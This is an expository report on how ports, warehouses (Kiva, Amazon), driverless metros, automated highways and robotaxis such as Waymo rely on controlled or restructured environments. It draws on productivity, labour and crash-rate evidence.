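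Containers with open tops or unusual weights usually require a person to step in, which interrupts the automated part of the terminal. Stakeholders told the GAO that rain and fog can also stop automated or remotely operated cranes by blocking their cameras and sensors, even when a driver in the cab might still see well enough to work. Aboard the ship, people still fasten and unfasten the containers by hand.

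Vehicles create a further difficulty, because improving one step puts pressure on the next. *Spatiotemporal Coordination of Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles in Automated Container Terminals*, published in 2026, is more favourable about cranes, reporting that automation has raised their productivity. It identifies the vehicles between quay and yard as the remaining constraint. When a large ship arrives, many boxes have to reach the same few parts of the yard in a short time, so vehicles queue at intersections and transfer points even if each one can drive well by itself.

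Gates have been easier to automate. Cameras read the numbers on lorries and containers, and radio tags identify them, so a clerk no longer has to stand in traffic to record them. At some terminals a clerk still checks the information, but from an office. By 2023, all ten of the largest US container ports had automated gates at one or more terminals, but only four had automated yard cranes. Most of the GAO's stakeholders agreed that gates and similar information systems improved performance. Automated gates need little rebuilding and, like barcodes and floor markers in other restructured places, let machines rely on marks instead of perception.

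### Why operators automate anyway

Managers of automated terminals rate automation more favorably than one would expect from the productivity figures. Knatz and colleagues identified 62 automated terminals in operation and received responses from 32. The managers scored their reasons for automating, and the benefits they got, from 0 to 7. Safety scored highest both as a reason and as a benefit, and it received the maximum score as a benefit at 19 terminals. All respondents reported that the cost of handling a container had fallen, although 38% had expected a larger reduction. More consistent performance was another leading benefit. Consistency may matter more to a shipping line than speed, because a ship that leaves one port late arrives late at the next.

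The survey is useful evidence about what operators value, but weaker evidence about performance, because senior managers were judging projects their own companies had paid for. It also covered only terminals running automated equipment, so it would have missed an operator like the one in the GAO report that tried remote cranes, found them slower and went back to conventional ones.

Automation can make terminals safer because operators fence off the automated yard, so fewer people work near heavy machinery. One operator told the GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month before it introduced automated cranes and none in the months since. The International Transport Forum, however, found little robust data showing an overall improvement in safety. Terminals that mix people with automated machines may even create new dangers.

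### How much cargo a terminal needs

Automated equipment has a high upfront cost, so a terminal needs a large and steady flow of containers to recover it. Ports measure cargo in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), and a 40-foot container counts as two. One stakeholder told the GAO that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to have a chance of recovering the investment. Most US container ports handle less than that. Some operators expected to take 10 to 20 years or more to recover their costs, by which time the equipment would be nearing the end of its life.

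The threshold is one person's estimate, and it is probably not a sharp line. Most automated terminals handle between 2 and 3 million TEU, according to Knatz and colleagues, so many are at or below it. The first phase of APM Terminals' Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam had a planned capacity of 2.5 to 3 million TEU, as Port Strategy reported, and the company later said the terminal was too small to get the full benefit of automation. The terminal had less cargo than it needed, and the company planned to double the site. Wages, land prices and the regularity of traffic presumably move the threshold up or down, as the cost comparison later in this report suggests.

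Experts disagree about which container traffic is regular enough to automate. Stakeholders cited by the GAO thought that automation suited ports where containers mostly move from one ship to another, because the work is simpler. The International Transport Forum thought the opposite, because shipping lines can easily move that business elsewhere and leave expensive machines idle. Knatz and colleagues found no strong relationship between this kind of traffic and automation.

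Empty land more clearly makes automation easier. An operator that automates an existing terminal has to give up part of its capacity during the work and run two systems side by side. One operator told the GAO that it would not have automated without acquiring undeveloped land next door.

China has had both new sites and enormous container volumes. People's Daily Online's *How Shanghai powers the world's fastest port operations?* (2026) describes hundreds of driverless vehicles and almost no people in sight at the fourth phase of Shanghai's Yangshan port. In Shenzhen, the Yantian East Terminal has automated quay cranes that can lift two containers at once, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Port crosses 30 million TEU mark three weeks earlier* (2026). So automation has spread to the quay since the International Transport Forum's report.

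These terminals show that automation can work at a very large scale, but not that it outperforms drivers. Both outlets belong to Chinese state media, and neither compares the automated terminals with conventional ones. Shanghai handled more than 200,000 TEU in a single day in 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shanghai Smashes Record Handling Over 200,000 TEU in One Day*, but that record covers the whole port. Some of the motives for automating are also not commercial. Knatz and colleagues describe the Yangshan terminal as partly a demonstration project for the port and a local crane manufacturer, and respondents from two Chinese terminals in their survey said subsidies had been an important reason to automate.

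Containers can still wait at a fast terminal for land transport. In 2021, full inland warehouses left containers sitting at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. China is now extending the automated system inland with a railway dedicated to moving containers to and from ships. China Daily's *Automated sea-rail line launched* (2026) calls it the country's first automated line of its kind.

### Dockworkers and automation

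Dockworkers have good reason to take automation seriously, since the container has already replaced much of their work. Their unions have sometimes won a share of the savings from containers. At US East and Gulf Coast ports, for example, shipping lines have paid dockworkers royalties based on the tonnage of container cargo.

In October 2024 the dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days, causing backlogs at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). The employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, but the dispute over automation went on until January 2025. Fortune (2025) cited an unnamed source who said that ports would get more freedom to modernise but would have to hire workers when they did. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) says will run until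 30 September 2030.

Agreements like this can remove much of the financial reason to automate. None of the US terminals in Knatz and colleagues' survey saved as much on labour as expected, perhaps because displaced workers had wage guarantees. S&P Global reported that a tentative West Coast contract even set the number of mechanics at automated terminals. The small number of automated US terminals is therefore poor evidence of what the technology can do. Unions explain less of the disappointing handling speeds, because speed doesn't depend on wages and operators elsewhere have reported the same problem.

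Port automation has also met opposition in Australia, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*. The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025) argues that ports are still a long way from full automation, citing a failed project in Auckland. The federation represents dockworkers and has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the International Transport Forum's findings on this point were much the same.

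The 2025 US contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). That definition still allows semi-automated cranes. Some of these cranes do most of the lift automatically, and a person guides the container for the last few inches, often from an office. For now, the ban restricts operators less than it might seem to, because they still need people for the final inches and for exceptions. It would restrict them more if a machine that could handle both became available before 2030.

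## Warehouses rebuilt around mobile robots

Port cranes move whole containers, but a warehouse that serves online shoppers has to handle individual items. If a customer orders one paperback and one phone charger, a person or a machine has to take each from its shelf and put both in a carton. Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that Mick Mountz founded in 2003, left that step to people and rebuilt nearly all the rest of the warehouse around it. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012, still uses the design, and has since tried to automate the step that Kiva left to people.

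### How the Kiva system works

Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, who all worked for Kiva, described its system in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (2008). They began with a large online bookseller that used the conventional automation of the time. Walking across the building for each order would waste hours, so the bookseller collects orders and splits them into batches. An order for two books then takes four people. Two pickers in different zones each fill a tote with books for many customers. Another worker empties the totes one book at a time onto a machine that tips each book into a chute, and a packer at the bottom puts the right books together. Much of the expensive machinery is needed only to sort the batches back into individual orders.

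Kiva brought the shelves to the worker. It kept products in pods, three-foot-square stacks of trays divided into bins. The pods stood in blocks in the middle of the floor, with workstations around the edge. Robots low enough to drive under the pods lifted them off the ground and carried them to the workers.

When an order arrives, a central program called the Job Manager assigns it to a station, preferably one whose other orders need the same products. It then chooses a pod that holds the product and a robot to fetch it. Each robot has its own software agent, which plans a route across the floor grid with A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. The robot takes the pod to the station and turns it if the product faces away from the worker. Lights and laser pointers show the worker which bin to reach into and which carton to fill, and a barcode scan confirms the product. The robot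 then parks the pod in any empty space, with popular pods closer to the stations.

The robot's job requires very little ability. *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) describes a robot with two drive wheels, a lift that raises a pod about two inches, and sensors that detect obstacles. The robot estimates its position from its own movements and corrects the estimate with cameras that read markers on the floor. It never has to recognise a product or find a bin, and every pod has the same underside. Wurman and colleagues wrote that working in a "controlled, known environment" greatly simplified the robots' design and made it practical. They contrasted this with search and rescue and landmine detection, where the surroundings are so difficult that cost-effective robots were still a long way off.

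Customer orders vary widely even though the warehouse floor is regular. According to Enright and Wurman, a typical Kiva customer stocked between 10,000 and 100,000 products or more, and about a fifth of those products made up 80% of the orders. A fast-moving pod might travel every 15 minutes and a slow one every two hours, so over two hours, giving the better parking space to the fast pod shortens eight trips instead of one. Raising the average number of items picked per delivery from one to two would roughly halve the number of robots needed. Pickers in an ordinary warehouse have to know where things are, but Kiva's software keeps track of this for them, so it can rearrange the stock continually.

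Kiva's system was also unusually quick to set up and easy to change. Conveyors and sorting machines took months to install and were hard to move afterwards, and most large warehouse projects took one to two years. Wurman and colleagues said that Kiva could get a 50-station warehouse running in weeks and had set up small two-station systems in a day. When an electrician at one site had to drive a cherry picker onto the floor to reach the rafters, Kiva's staff blocked off the area in software, and the robots went round it while orders continued. Much of the environment consisted of floor markers, loose shelves and a digital map, so it was easier to change than an automated port's yard.

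### The makers' figures

The same paper estimated what the bookseller would save by switching to Kiva. The bookseller ships 100,000 boxes a day, with two items in each. Its existing system needs 75 people at a time to pick, sort and pack, over two eight-hour shifts. With Kiva, each worker could pick 500 items an hour, so:

- 200,000 items ÷ 500 an hour = 400 hours of picking a day
- 400 hours ÷ 16 hours of operation = 25 stations, with one worker at each
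- 50 fewer workers × 16 hours × $10 an hour = $8,000 a day
- $8,000 × 250 working days = $2 million a year

The 75 workers in the old system together worked 1,200 hours a day, and each handled about 167 items an hour. The saving therefore depends on Kiva making each worker three times as productive. The equipment could in principle support that rate, since a station with a short queue of robots could show the worker a new pod face every six seconds, or 600 an hour.

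The bookseller is hypothetical, and the figures come from the company selling the robots. The $2 million counts only wages, and the warehouse would need about 200 robots, plus pods, stations and software. The paper gives no price, but it says companies considering Kiva usually projected a return on investment in one to three years. If wages were the only saving, the bookseller could have paid roughly $2 to $6 million for the system.

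Results from real sites were in the same range, although they also came from Kiva. At a Staples office supply warehouse in Pennsylvania, pickers using Kiva filled orders at more than twice the rate of pickers on the old conveyors. At a warehouse that sent out candy samples, one picker filled five to six times as many orders as before. That comparison favored Kiva, because the picker had previously driven a forklift to collect each product. Enright and Wurman, who also worked for Kiva, put the usual gain at two to three times and attributed it to pickers no longer having to walk.

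Evidence from outside the company is less favourable. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, studied an American online retailer that uses robots at some warehouses and older methods at others, and found no significant difference in productivity between the two kinds of warehouse. The finding is a brief remark in a study of working conditions, and the retailer's robots include a type very different from Kiva's. But it suggests that a company cannot count on doubling its output per worker just by installing robots. The gain presumably depends on how much walking the old system involved and whether the new one can keep workers supplied with pods.

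### The work left at the station

Kiva's system removed the walking, the searching and most of the sorting, but people still handled the individual products. They filled the bins at some stations and emptied them at others, spending from four seconds to two minutes on each pod. A worker might have to pull a charger from under a bottle of shampoo, notice that the bottle has leaked, and fit the charger into a carton beside a book. Most adults can do this without training, but in 2008 no machine could do it reliably for 100,000 different products.

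Putting every item in an identical tray wouldn't remove this step, because somebody would have to load the trays. It would also waste space, since a lipstick would take up as much room as a kettle. The problem mostly disappears when the products are alike. Wurman and colleagues noted that older automated storage machines worked very fast with uniform goods such as CDs.

The job at the station is also much easier to learn. An employee who wrote training materials for the retailer in Kowalski's study said that pickers could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, compared with several weeks for the older methods. This helps a company with high staff turnover a lot, but it leaves workers with less to learn and less to decide.

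Kowalski measured this by surveying 1,506 hourly workers at 16 of the retailer's warehouses. Five warehouses used carts that workers pulled by hand, six used conveyors and five used robots. The company, products and procedures were the same at all 16, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different employers. Between 52% and 58% of eligible workers responded, depending on the technology their warehouse used.

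Kowalski converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1 and adjusted for differences in pay, age, department, length of service and several other things. The results for robots and conveyors, compared with hand-pulled carts, were:

| Measure | Robots | Conveyors |
|---|---|---|
| Control over decisions | −0.066 | −0.068 |
| Variety and learning | −0.059 | −0.064 |
| Support from coworkers | −0.048 | −0.034 (not significant) |
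| Job satisfaction | −0.062 | −0.064 |
| Intention to look for another job | +0.080 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Physical demands | +0.031 (not significant) | +0.032 (not significant) |

Workers at the robot sites rated their jobs lower than workers at the cart sites did, but not significantly differently from workers at the conveyor sites. So Kowalski found no sign that robots improved the work or that they were worse than earlier automation. The differences are modest, with a gap in satisfaction, for example, of about 0.6 points on the original scale of 0 to 10.

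That gap also depends on the adjustments. Before them, average satisfaction was slightly higher at the robot sites (6.94) than at the cart sites (6.84). Adjusting makes sense because the warehouses were surveyed at different times and half of them were in an unrelated experiment. But with only 16 sites, a few unusual ones could affect the results considerably. Kowalski calls the findings correlational, and only about a third of the workers at robot sites had been there before the robots arrived.

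Comparing two types of robot at the same retailer helps to identify the cause. One type, like Kiva's robots, brings shelves to a worker who stays in a small area. The other is a motorised cart that accompanies workers around the building or carries goods between them. People who worked with the shelf-carrying robots reported higher physical demands (by 0.078), less support from coworkers and less job security than those who worked with the carts. This fits Kowalski's explanation that confinement causes much of the harm. When the robots end the walking, workers also lose a chance to move about and talk.

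Kowalski measures physical demands with a single question about how much energy people have left after work, which can't show whether robots cause or prevent injuries. According to Fortune (2024), Amazon said that injuries in 2023 were 8.5% lower at its robotic warehouses than at its non-automated ones. Amazon was comparing its own buildings, which may also differ in the weight of the goods or the age of the site. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), whose study Kowalski cites, found higher rates of repetitive motion injuries among people working with warehouse robots. Both findings could be correct, since a worker who no longer pulls a heavy cart but reaches into a bin every few seconds all day is less likely to strain their back and more likely to injure a shoulder or wrist.

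Fortune (2025) covered an investigation that put Amazon's overall injury rate at nearly twice the industry average, a finding Amazon rejected. Even if the finding is correct, a company-wide rate can't separate the effect of robots from that of the pace of work.

The effect of robots on the number of jobs is harder to assess. The retailer in Kowalski's study did not lay anyone off after introducing them, according to its managers and personnel records. World Trade Scanner's *Amazon Plans to Replace 160,000 Jobs with in Workforce of 1.2mn Robots* recounts that in 2025 the New York Times viewed internal documents about Amazon's more ambitious automation plans. The economist Daron Acemoglu said Amazon would become "a net job destroyer" if the plans worked out. Udit Madan, who leads Amazon's operations, replied that the company had a history of using savings from automation to create other jobs,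 such as at new rural delivery depots. Growing sales could keep total employment up for a while even if each parcel needs much less work.

### Robot arms at Amazon

In 2011 the largest Kiva installation had 1,000 robots. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses by August 2026. Most public information about them comes from Amazon's own announcements, which are better evidence of what the company is trying than of how well those efforts work.

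The original layout is still in use, and its basic division of labour has lasted for about twenty years. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of a site in Kent that can handle a million items a day. The site uses pods, people at workstations, and robots called Hercules, an updated version of Kiva's.

Amazon has tried to automate the handling too, starting with the easier objects. Sealed parcels are easier to pick up than loose products because they usually have a flat side and a label. Robin, an arm that moves parcels, was in use at dozens of warehouses by late 2024, according to ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots*. Amazon's other new robots, including Sparrow, an arm that picks up individual products, were still being tested or not yet widely used.

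Amazon has also changed how it stores products. *The Robots Fueling Amazon's Automation* describes the old pods as towers of fabric-fronted cubbies, where workers reached in and felt around for the product. The newer system, Sequoia, keeps products in totes that machinery brings to a workstation. Amazon says one version holds more than 30 million items and uses thousands of mobile robots and a set of robotic arms. It promotes the system mainly as sparing people from stretching and squatting. But an open tote also suits robots, since a camera can view the contents from above and an arm can reach in without pushing fabric aside. The redesign makes the remaining work easier for people and easier to automate, much as IBM's snap-together printer suited both human and robot assemblers.

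Vulcan, Amazon's arm with a sense of touch, relies more on the machine's own ability. In a crowded bin, a camera can't easily detect whether an object is stuck or how hard the arm is pressing on the one behind it. Force sensors can, so the arm can stop or adjust before it crushes something. A robot with enough of this ability could work with bins that Amazon had arranged for human hands. But somebody would still have to deal with the products it couldn't handle, and the cost of those exceptions would depend on how often they occur and how quickly the robot recognises them.

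Not every attempt has lasted. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on the company's website, presented it as a way to reduce repetitive tasks and speed up delivery. By 25 February 2026 Amazon had added a note to the article saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would continue to use the underlying technology. The note gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the arms were too unreliable, too expensive or less useful than another design. The withdrawal is still a good reason not to count announcements as deployments.

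Proteus, a mobile robot without an arm, reduces the need for a different part of the restructuring, the barriers between robots and people. Earlier mobile robots ran along defined tracks inside cages, according to The Independent. Amazon built Proteus to move among its workers, so it must detect and avoid them. In June 2026 the company introduced a version that takes instructions in conversational language, as BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reported. Amazon plans to start using it in Europe in 2027, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026).

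The new Proteus is more general than a Kiva robot in where it can go and how people can direct it. The warehouse needs fewer fences, and workers can tell the robot what to do without learning a special interface. But it is no better than a Kiva robot at taking a charger out of a bin. Amazon has been replacing restructuring with more capable robots in some parts of the warehouse while adding restructuring in others.

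### Delivery stations

Delivery stations, the last buildings parcels pass through before reaching customers, have changed much less than the large warehouses. Workers there often sort parcels by hand, load them into bags and set the bags out for drivers. In August 2026 several outlets described an Amazon plan to automate these stations fully. Their accounts trace back to Business Insider, which had obtained an internal planning document about Project Tetromino.

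The document proposed a pilot site in 2028 at a cost of $103 million, five more sites in 2029 at about $85 million each, and another ten in 2030, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026). Each site would process parcels about 2.5 times as fast as the current design. An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the details were inaccurate and did not reflect the company's current plans, and called the project one of many early-stage concepts. The figures show what some people at Amazon were considering, and the sites may never be built.

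Business Insider reported that a key technology for Amazon's rebuilt delivery stations could come from Boxbot, a Californian startup whose machines use conveyors and storage trays to put parcels in the order a van needs them. Boxbot says this is up to ten times faster than doing it by hand, although Bishop gives no independent test. The system uses learned software, but the parcels still travel through a building designed around trays. Spending $85 million on each rebuilt site would be hard to justify if Amazon expected robots to be able to take over the work in an ordinary delivery station within a few years.

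### Better hands on a rebuilt floor

Bishop reported that Amazon planned to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026, so machine manipulation is expanding, though mostly inside restructured warehouses. Amazon says its site in Shreveport, Louisiana, combines eight robotics systems, with Sequoia at the centre. Fortune reported that Amazon expected such automation to process orders 25% faster and reduce the cost of serving customers by 25%. Those expectations were for the whole set of changes, so they can't show how much the arms contribute.

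It makes sense to use robot arms and the rebuilt floor together because they do different jobs. The floor saves workers from walking and searching for products, and an arm replaces the hand that picks them at the station. An arm that could pick anything would make the worker at the station unnecessary, but it would still need something to bring it the products.

The bookseller's figures give a rough estimate of how much the Kiva system would help a more capable robot. Suppose a humanoid could do everything a human picker does, at the same speed. In the conventional warehouse it would pick 167 items an hour, and the bookseller would need 75 humanoids. At Kiva stations, 25 would be enough. Unless the 50 extra robots cost less than the pods, carriers and software, the bookseller would do better to put the humanoids at stations, where they wouldn't need legs and a fixed arm would probably be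 cheaper still.

This calculation uses the makers' optimistic estimate of the productivity gain. If the gain is as small as it was at Kowalski's retailer, the rebuilt floor would be worth much less to robots too. The calculation also assumes a large, steady volume of orders. A small shop's stockroom may never have enough orders to pay for any floor system, so a capable robot that works with ordinary shelves would have less competition there.

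More capable robots could still make some of the restructuring unnecessary. A robot that can feel its way around a crowded bin reduces the need to move stock into totes, and robots that can safely avoid people reduce the need for cages. The lights and laser pointers that guide human workers at the stations would also become unnecessary if robots did the picking. But companies are unlikely to give up the moving shelves until there is a cheaper way to bring products to the people or robots picking them.

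## Driverless cars in mapped and limited areas

A Kiva robot met few surprises, because the warehouse's owner controlled the floor and kept people off it. A driverless car has to share public streets. Its makers can't rebuild much of that environment, but they can choose where the car drives. The conditions in which engineers intend an automated vehicle to drive are called its operational design domain, and they can include the area, the types of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed.

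Driverless metros, robotaxis and a car that could drive anywhere lie on one scale, from the most limited domain to the least. A metro train's domain is a closed track built for it, and a robotaxi's is a set of ordinary streets that its operator has picked and mapped in advance. Most of the industry uses the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering organisation. Robotaxis are at level 4, which means they can drive without a person ready to take over, but only inside their domain. A level 5 car could drive itself wherever a person reasonably could.

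### Trains without drivers

The rails steer a metro train, so the computer mainly has to control its speed, stop it in the right place, work the doors and keep it away from other trains. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep out cars and most people. Many lines also have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is there. UITP, the international association of public transport, grades this automation from 0 to 4. Its *Automated metros* places a tram driven by sight in street traffic at grade 0 and a train with no staff on board at grade 4.

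Trains without staff have carried passengers for more than 40 years. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) maps the cities that had them, including Paris, Singapore and smaller cities such as Rennes and Brescia. The world had 1,007 km of such lines at the end of 2017. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives a total of 1,686 km for 2023. By 2026 the total had passed 2,300 km, according to research by the operator RATP Dev, summarised in Railway Pro's *Study*. Riyadh built six automated lines, 176 km in all, in a single phase. They carried more than 200 million passengers between December 2024 and March 2026.

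Even so, these lines made up only 9% of the world's metro length in 2023, although the technology was four decades old and a metro tunnel is about as controlled as a public place can be. The main obstacle is existing infrastructure, as it was for ports. Automation can be designed into a new line, but most of the network already exists, and operators in Paris and Nuremberg began converting conventional lines only in the 2010s. RATP Dev, which runs automated lines and has an interest in promoting them, based its research on about 30 interviews with people in the industry. It found that conversion changes jobs and how work is organised as well as the equipment, and that passengers still want to see staff when they need help.

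A metro also runs only where someone has paid to build track. Most journeys start and end elsewhere, so engineers have long wanted to give ordinary roads some of a metro's advantages.

### The automated highway

In 1991 the US Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop an automated highway prototype and to have the first automated road or test track working by 1997. The department set up a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and California's transport department. It planned to spend about $20 million a year for seven years, and the consortium was supposed to choose a design for the whole country by the end of that period.

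The main attraction was capacity. Cars that a computer controls could drive faster and closer together, so a city could carry more traffic without building more lanes. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) describes three broad ways of doing it, which differed in how much work the road did:

- Each car relies on its own sensors and computer and shares lanes with ordinary traffic.
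- The cars also exchange information with each other, which lets them coordinate when they merge or brake.
- The road helps to control the cars, which travel in close groups, called platoons, on lanes of their own behind barriers.

The equipment in each car could be cheaper if the road provided more help with driving. Cars that drove independently would need little public spending but would cost motorists more.

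The third approach did best in the consortium's computer models. The consortium assumed that an ordinary lane carries 2,200 vehicles an hour. Platoons on dedicated lanes could carry between 2,300 and 11,000, and separate automated cars on dedicated lanes between 1,500 and 5,000. Automated cars mixed with ordinary traffic offered little or no gain. The modelled conditions were favourable to automation, since there were no lorries and no car joined or left the road between the start and the end.

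In August 1997 the consortium demonstrated its technology on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego, and offered rides to the public. Concrete barriers already separated these lanes from other traffic. Workers had set magnets into the road surface, one every metre according to Banasiak in the trade magazine *Roads & Bridges*. Eight Buicks followed the magnets in single file, accelerating, braking and overtaking together. On the same road, Carnegie Mellon showed buses and cars that used their own sensors to avoid obstacles and change lanes. Both approaches worked, but the Transportation Research Board pointed out that the consortium had designed the event more to display the technology than to assess it.

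Four months later the department withdrew the consortium's funding. The Transportation Research Board's committee agreed with the decision. It thought that nobody could have settled the technical and social questions in seven years, and that the consortium could hardly judge automated highways fairly while having to promote them. Cheon's *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)* lists this conflict and the difficulty of reaching a consensus as limitations of the programme.

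The capacity gains also depended on dedicated lanes, which state and local officials doubted they could pay for or defend politically. The consortium estimated that the lanes would cost about as much as car-pool lanes, which is a lot for lanes that most cars can't use. At first, there would have been few lanes for automated cars and few automated cars to use them. Because officials were so reluctant, the consortium kept the mixed-traffic design under consideration, although its own models showed little benefit from it. Some experts also expected only a marginal improvement in safety, because urban freeways account for a fairly small share of the most serious crashes.

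The next advances came from vehicles that didn't need specially equipped roads. The US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and none finished. Five finished the following year. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. A robotaxi can earn fares on an ordinary street even if no other car is automated, so its maker doesn't have to persuade a highway department to equip the roads or wait for other motorists to automate their cars. But it doesn't fit more traffic into a lane, which was the main purpose of the automated highway.

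### Equipped roads in China

China has revived the idea of equipping roads for driverless cars, this time without dedicated lanes. Its programmes for "vehicle-road-cloud integration" put cameras, other sensors and radio transmitters at junctions and connect them to computing centres. An approaching car with a receiver can pick up the state of the traffic lights or the position of a cyclist hidden behind a bus, while cars without one use the road as before. In 2024 the government chose 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots.

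A roadside camera can give a car a view from another position, which no improvement to the car itself can do. It is much less useful for making the car simpler. Most roads have no such equipment, and transmitters sometimes fail, so the car must be able to drive safely without them and still needs nearly all the same abilities. Dedicated lanes would have avoided this problem, since an automated highway could keep out every car that didn't fit the system.

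Chinese robotaxi companies equip their cars with a full set of sensors, and some, including WeRide, also operate in Abu Dhabi, outside the Chinese programme, so their cars evidently don't depend on China's roadside equipment. That equipment may still make the cars safer or smoother, but counting equipped junctions or completed rides wouldn't show whether it does. A good test would run the same cars through the same junctions with the radio link on and off.

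### How a robotaxi makes a trip

Before Waymo carries passengers in an area, people drive its cars along the streets to record them, and the company turns the recordings into a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights. The map does a similar job to the floor markers in a Kiva warehouse, but it doesn't require any physical changes to the streets.

A robotaxi company first checks a trip when a customer orders it. Its app won't offer the ride if the pick-up point or destination is outside the service area, and the company can stop taking orders in a storm or flood. A human taxi driver might refuse such a trip too, but the company can enforce the rule on every car.

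Once it sets off, the car finds its position by matching data from its sensors against the map. The sensors include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Because the map already gives the position of the next traffic light, the software mainly has to identify its colour. The map can't contain pedestrians, cyclists or other cars, so the software has to detect them, predict what they will do and choose a path.

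When the car can't interpret a scene with enough confidence, such as cones that may or may not close a lane, it can request help from a remote human agent. Waymo says the agent gives the car additional information in challenging or uncommon situations. The car stays in control of the driving, unlike in a handover, where a person takes over.

If neither the software nor the agent can find a way forward, the car tries to end the trip safely, usually by pulling over. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. In terms of Ashby's law, the operator has reduced the disturbances by choosing the streets, and it accepts a wider range of outcomes by letting some trips end at the side of the road. A stopped car is a nuisance on a quiet street but a hazard in a fast lane. A later section covers the problems that arise when a whole fleet stops at once.

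People disagree about whether remote help makes the cars less than autonomous. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as calling the driving "highly automated" but not autonomous, because people out of sight still play a large part in it. Waymo replies that an outside audit found its programme consistent with industry best practice, and its cars autonomous by that standard. For the economics of automation, the label matters less than how many cars one remote agent can look after. The cars save nearly all the labour of driving if one agent helps each of 50 cars for a minute an hour, but none if the agent has to watch a single car all day.

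### Are the tracks still there?

In 2014, Autor used Google's car as an example of environmental control. He wrote that it looked as flexible as a human driver but was really more like "a train running on invisible tracks", and he repeated a remark by computer scientists that it drove on maps, not roads. Engineers had curated the maps by hand, and the car could not drive on roads they had not mapped. It could brake for obstacles or steer around them, but if something contradicted the map's fixed features, such as an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic in place of a signal, the person behind the wheel had to take over.

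The comparison with a train no longer fits how the car deals with other road users. Waymo has described a large learned model that interprets the sensor data, predicts how other road users will move and generates possible paths. The company also notes that its fleet now drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly encounters pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. These encounters can't be mapped in advance, and a train could do little in response except brake.

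The time it takes to prepare a new city has also fallen. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it had added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By November 2026 it had 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Money and permits affect this pace as well as technology, but the company could hardly have added eight areas in about a year if each one still required the manual work that Autor described. Waymo still maps an area before it carries passengers there, but the preparation now takes much less work.

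Tesla's cars rely on cameras and a learned driving system, without lidar or detailed street maps prepared by the company. The version of the system that Tesla sold to American motorists in 2025 was general in where it could drive, since it would attempt most roads in the country, but the person in the driver's seat had to watch it constantly and take over when it went wrong.

When Tesla started a robotaxi service in June 2025, it limited the service to part of Austin, and at first an employee rode in the front passenger seat. A company that needs less mapping still needs a limited area if it wants to remove the supervisor, because somebody has to establish that the car is safe enough alone, and this is easier for part of one city than for a country.

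Tesla's safety record is harder to assess than Waymo's. Its figures for privately owned cars come from driving supervised by an attentive person, so they don't measure how well the software drives alone. In February 2026, Fortune put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at four to eight times that of human drivers. That rate is based on far fewer miles than Waymo has driven, and it depends on what counts as a crash. Robotaxi operators have to report even very light contact, while people don't report most of their minor collisions to the police. The rate is a reason for concern about the service at that time, but it isn't enough to determine whether a car needs a detailed map, because the two companies also differ in sensors, software and years of experience.

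### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The injury crashes work out as follows, per million miles:

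| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

At the human rate, cars driving the same distance would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes. Waymo's were in about 180.

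The human rate varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86, so the percentage for each city depends mostly on how often people crash there. Waymo's steady rate is good evidence that its driving transfers between these cities, which would be surprising if the cars only followed a script for each street.

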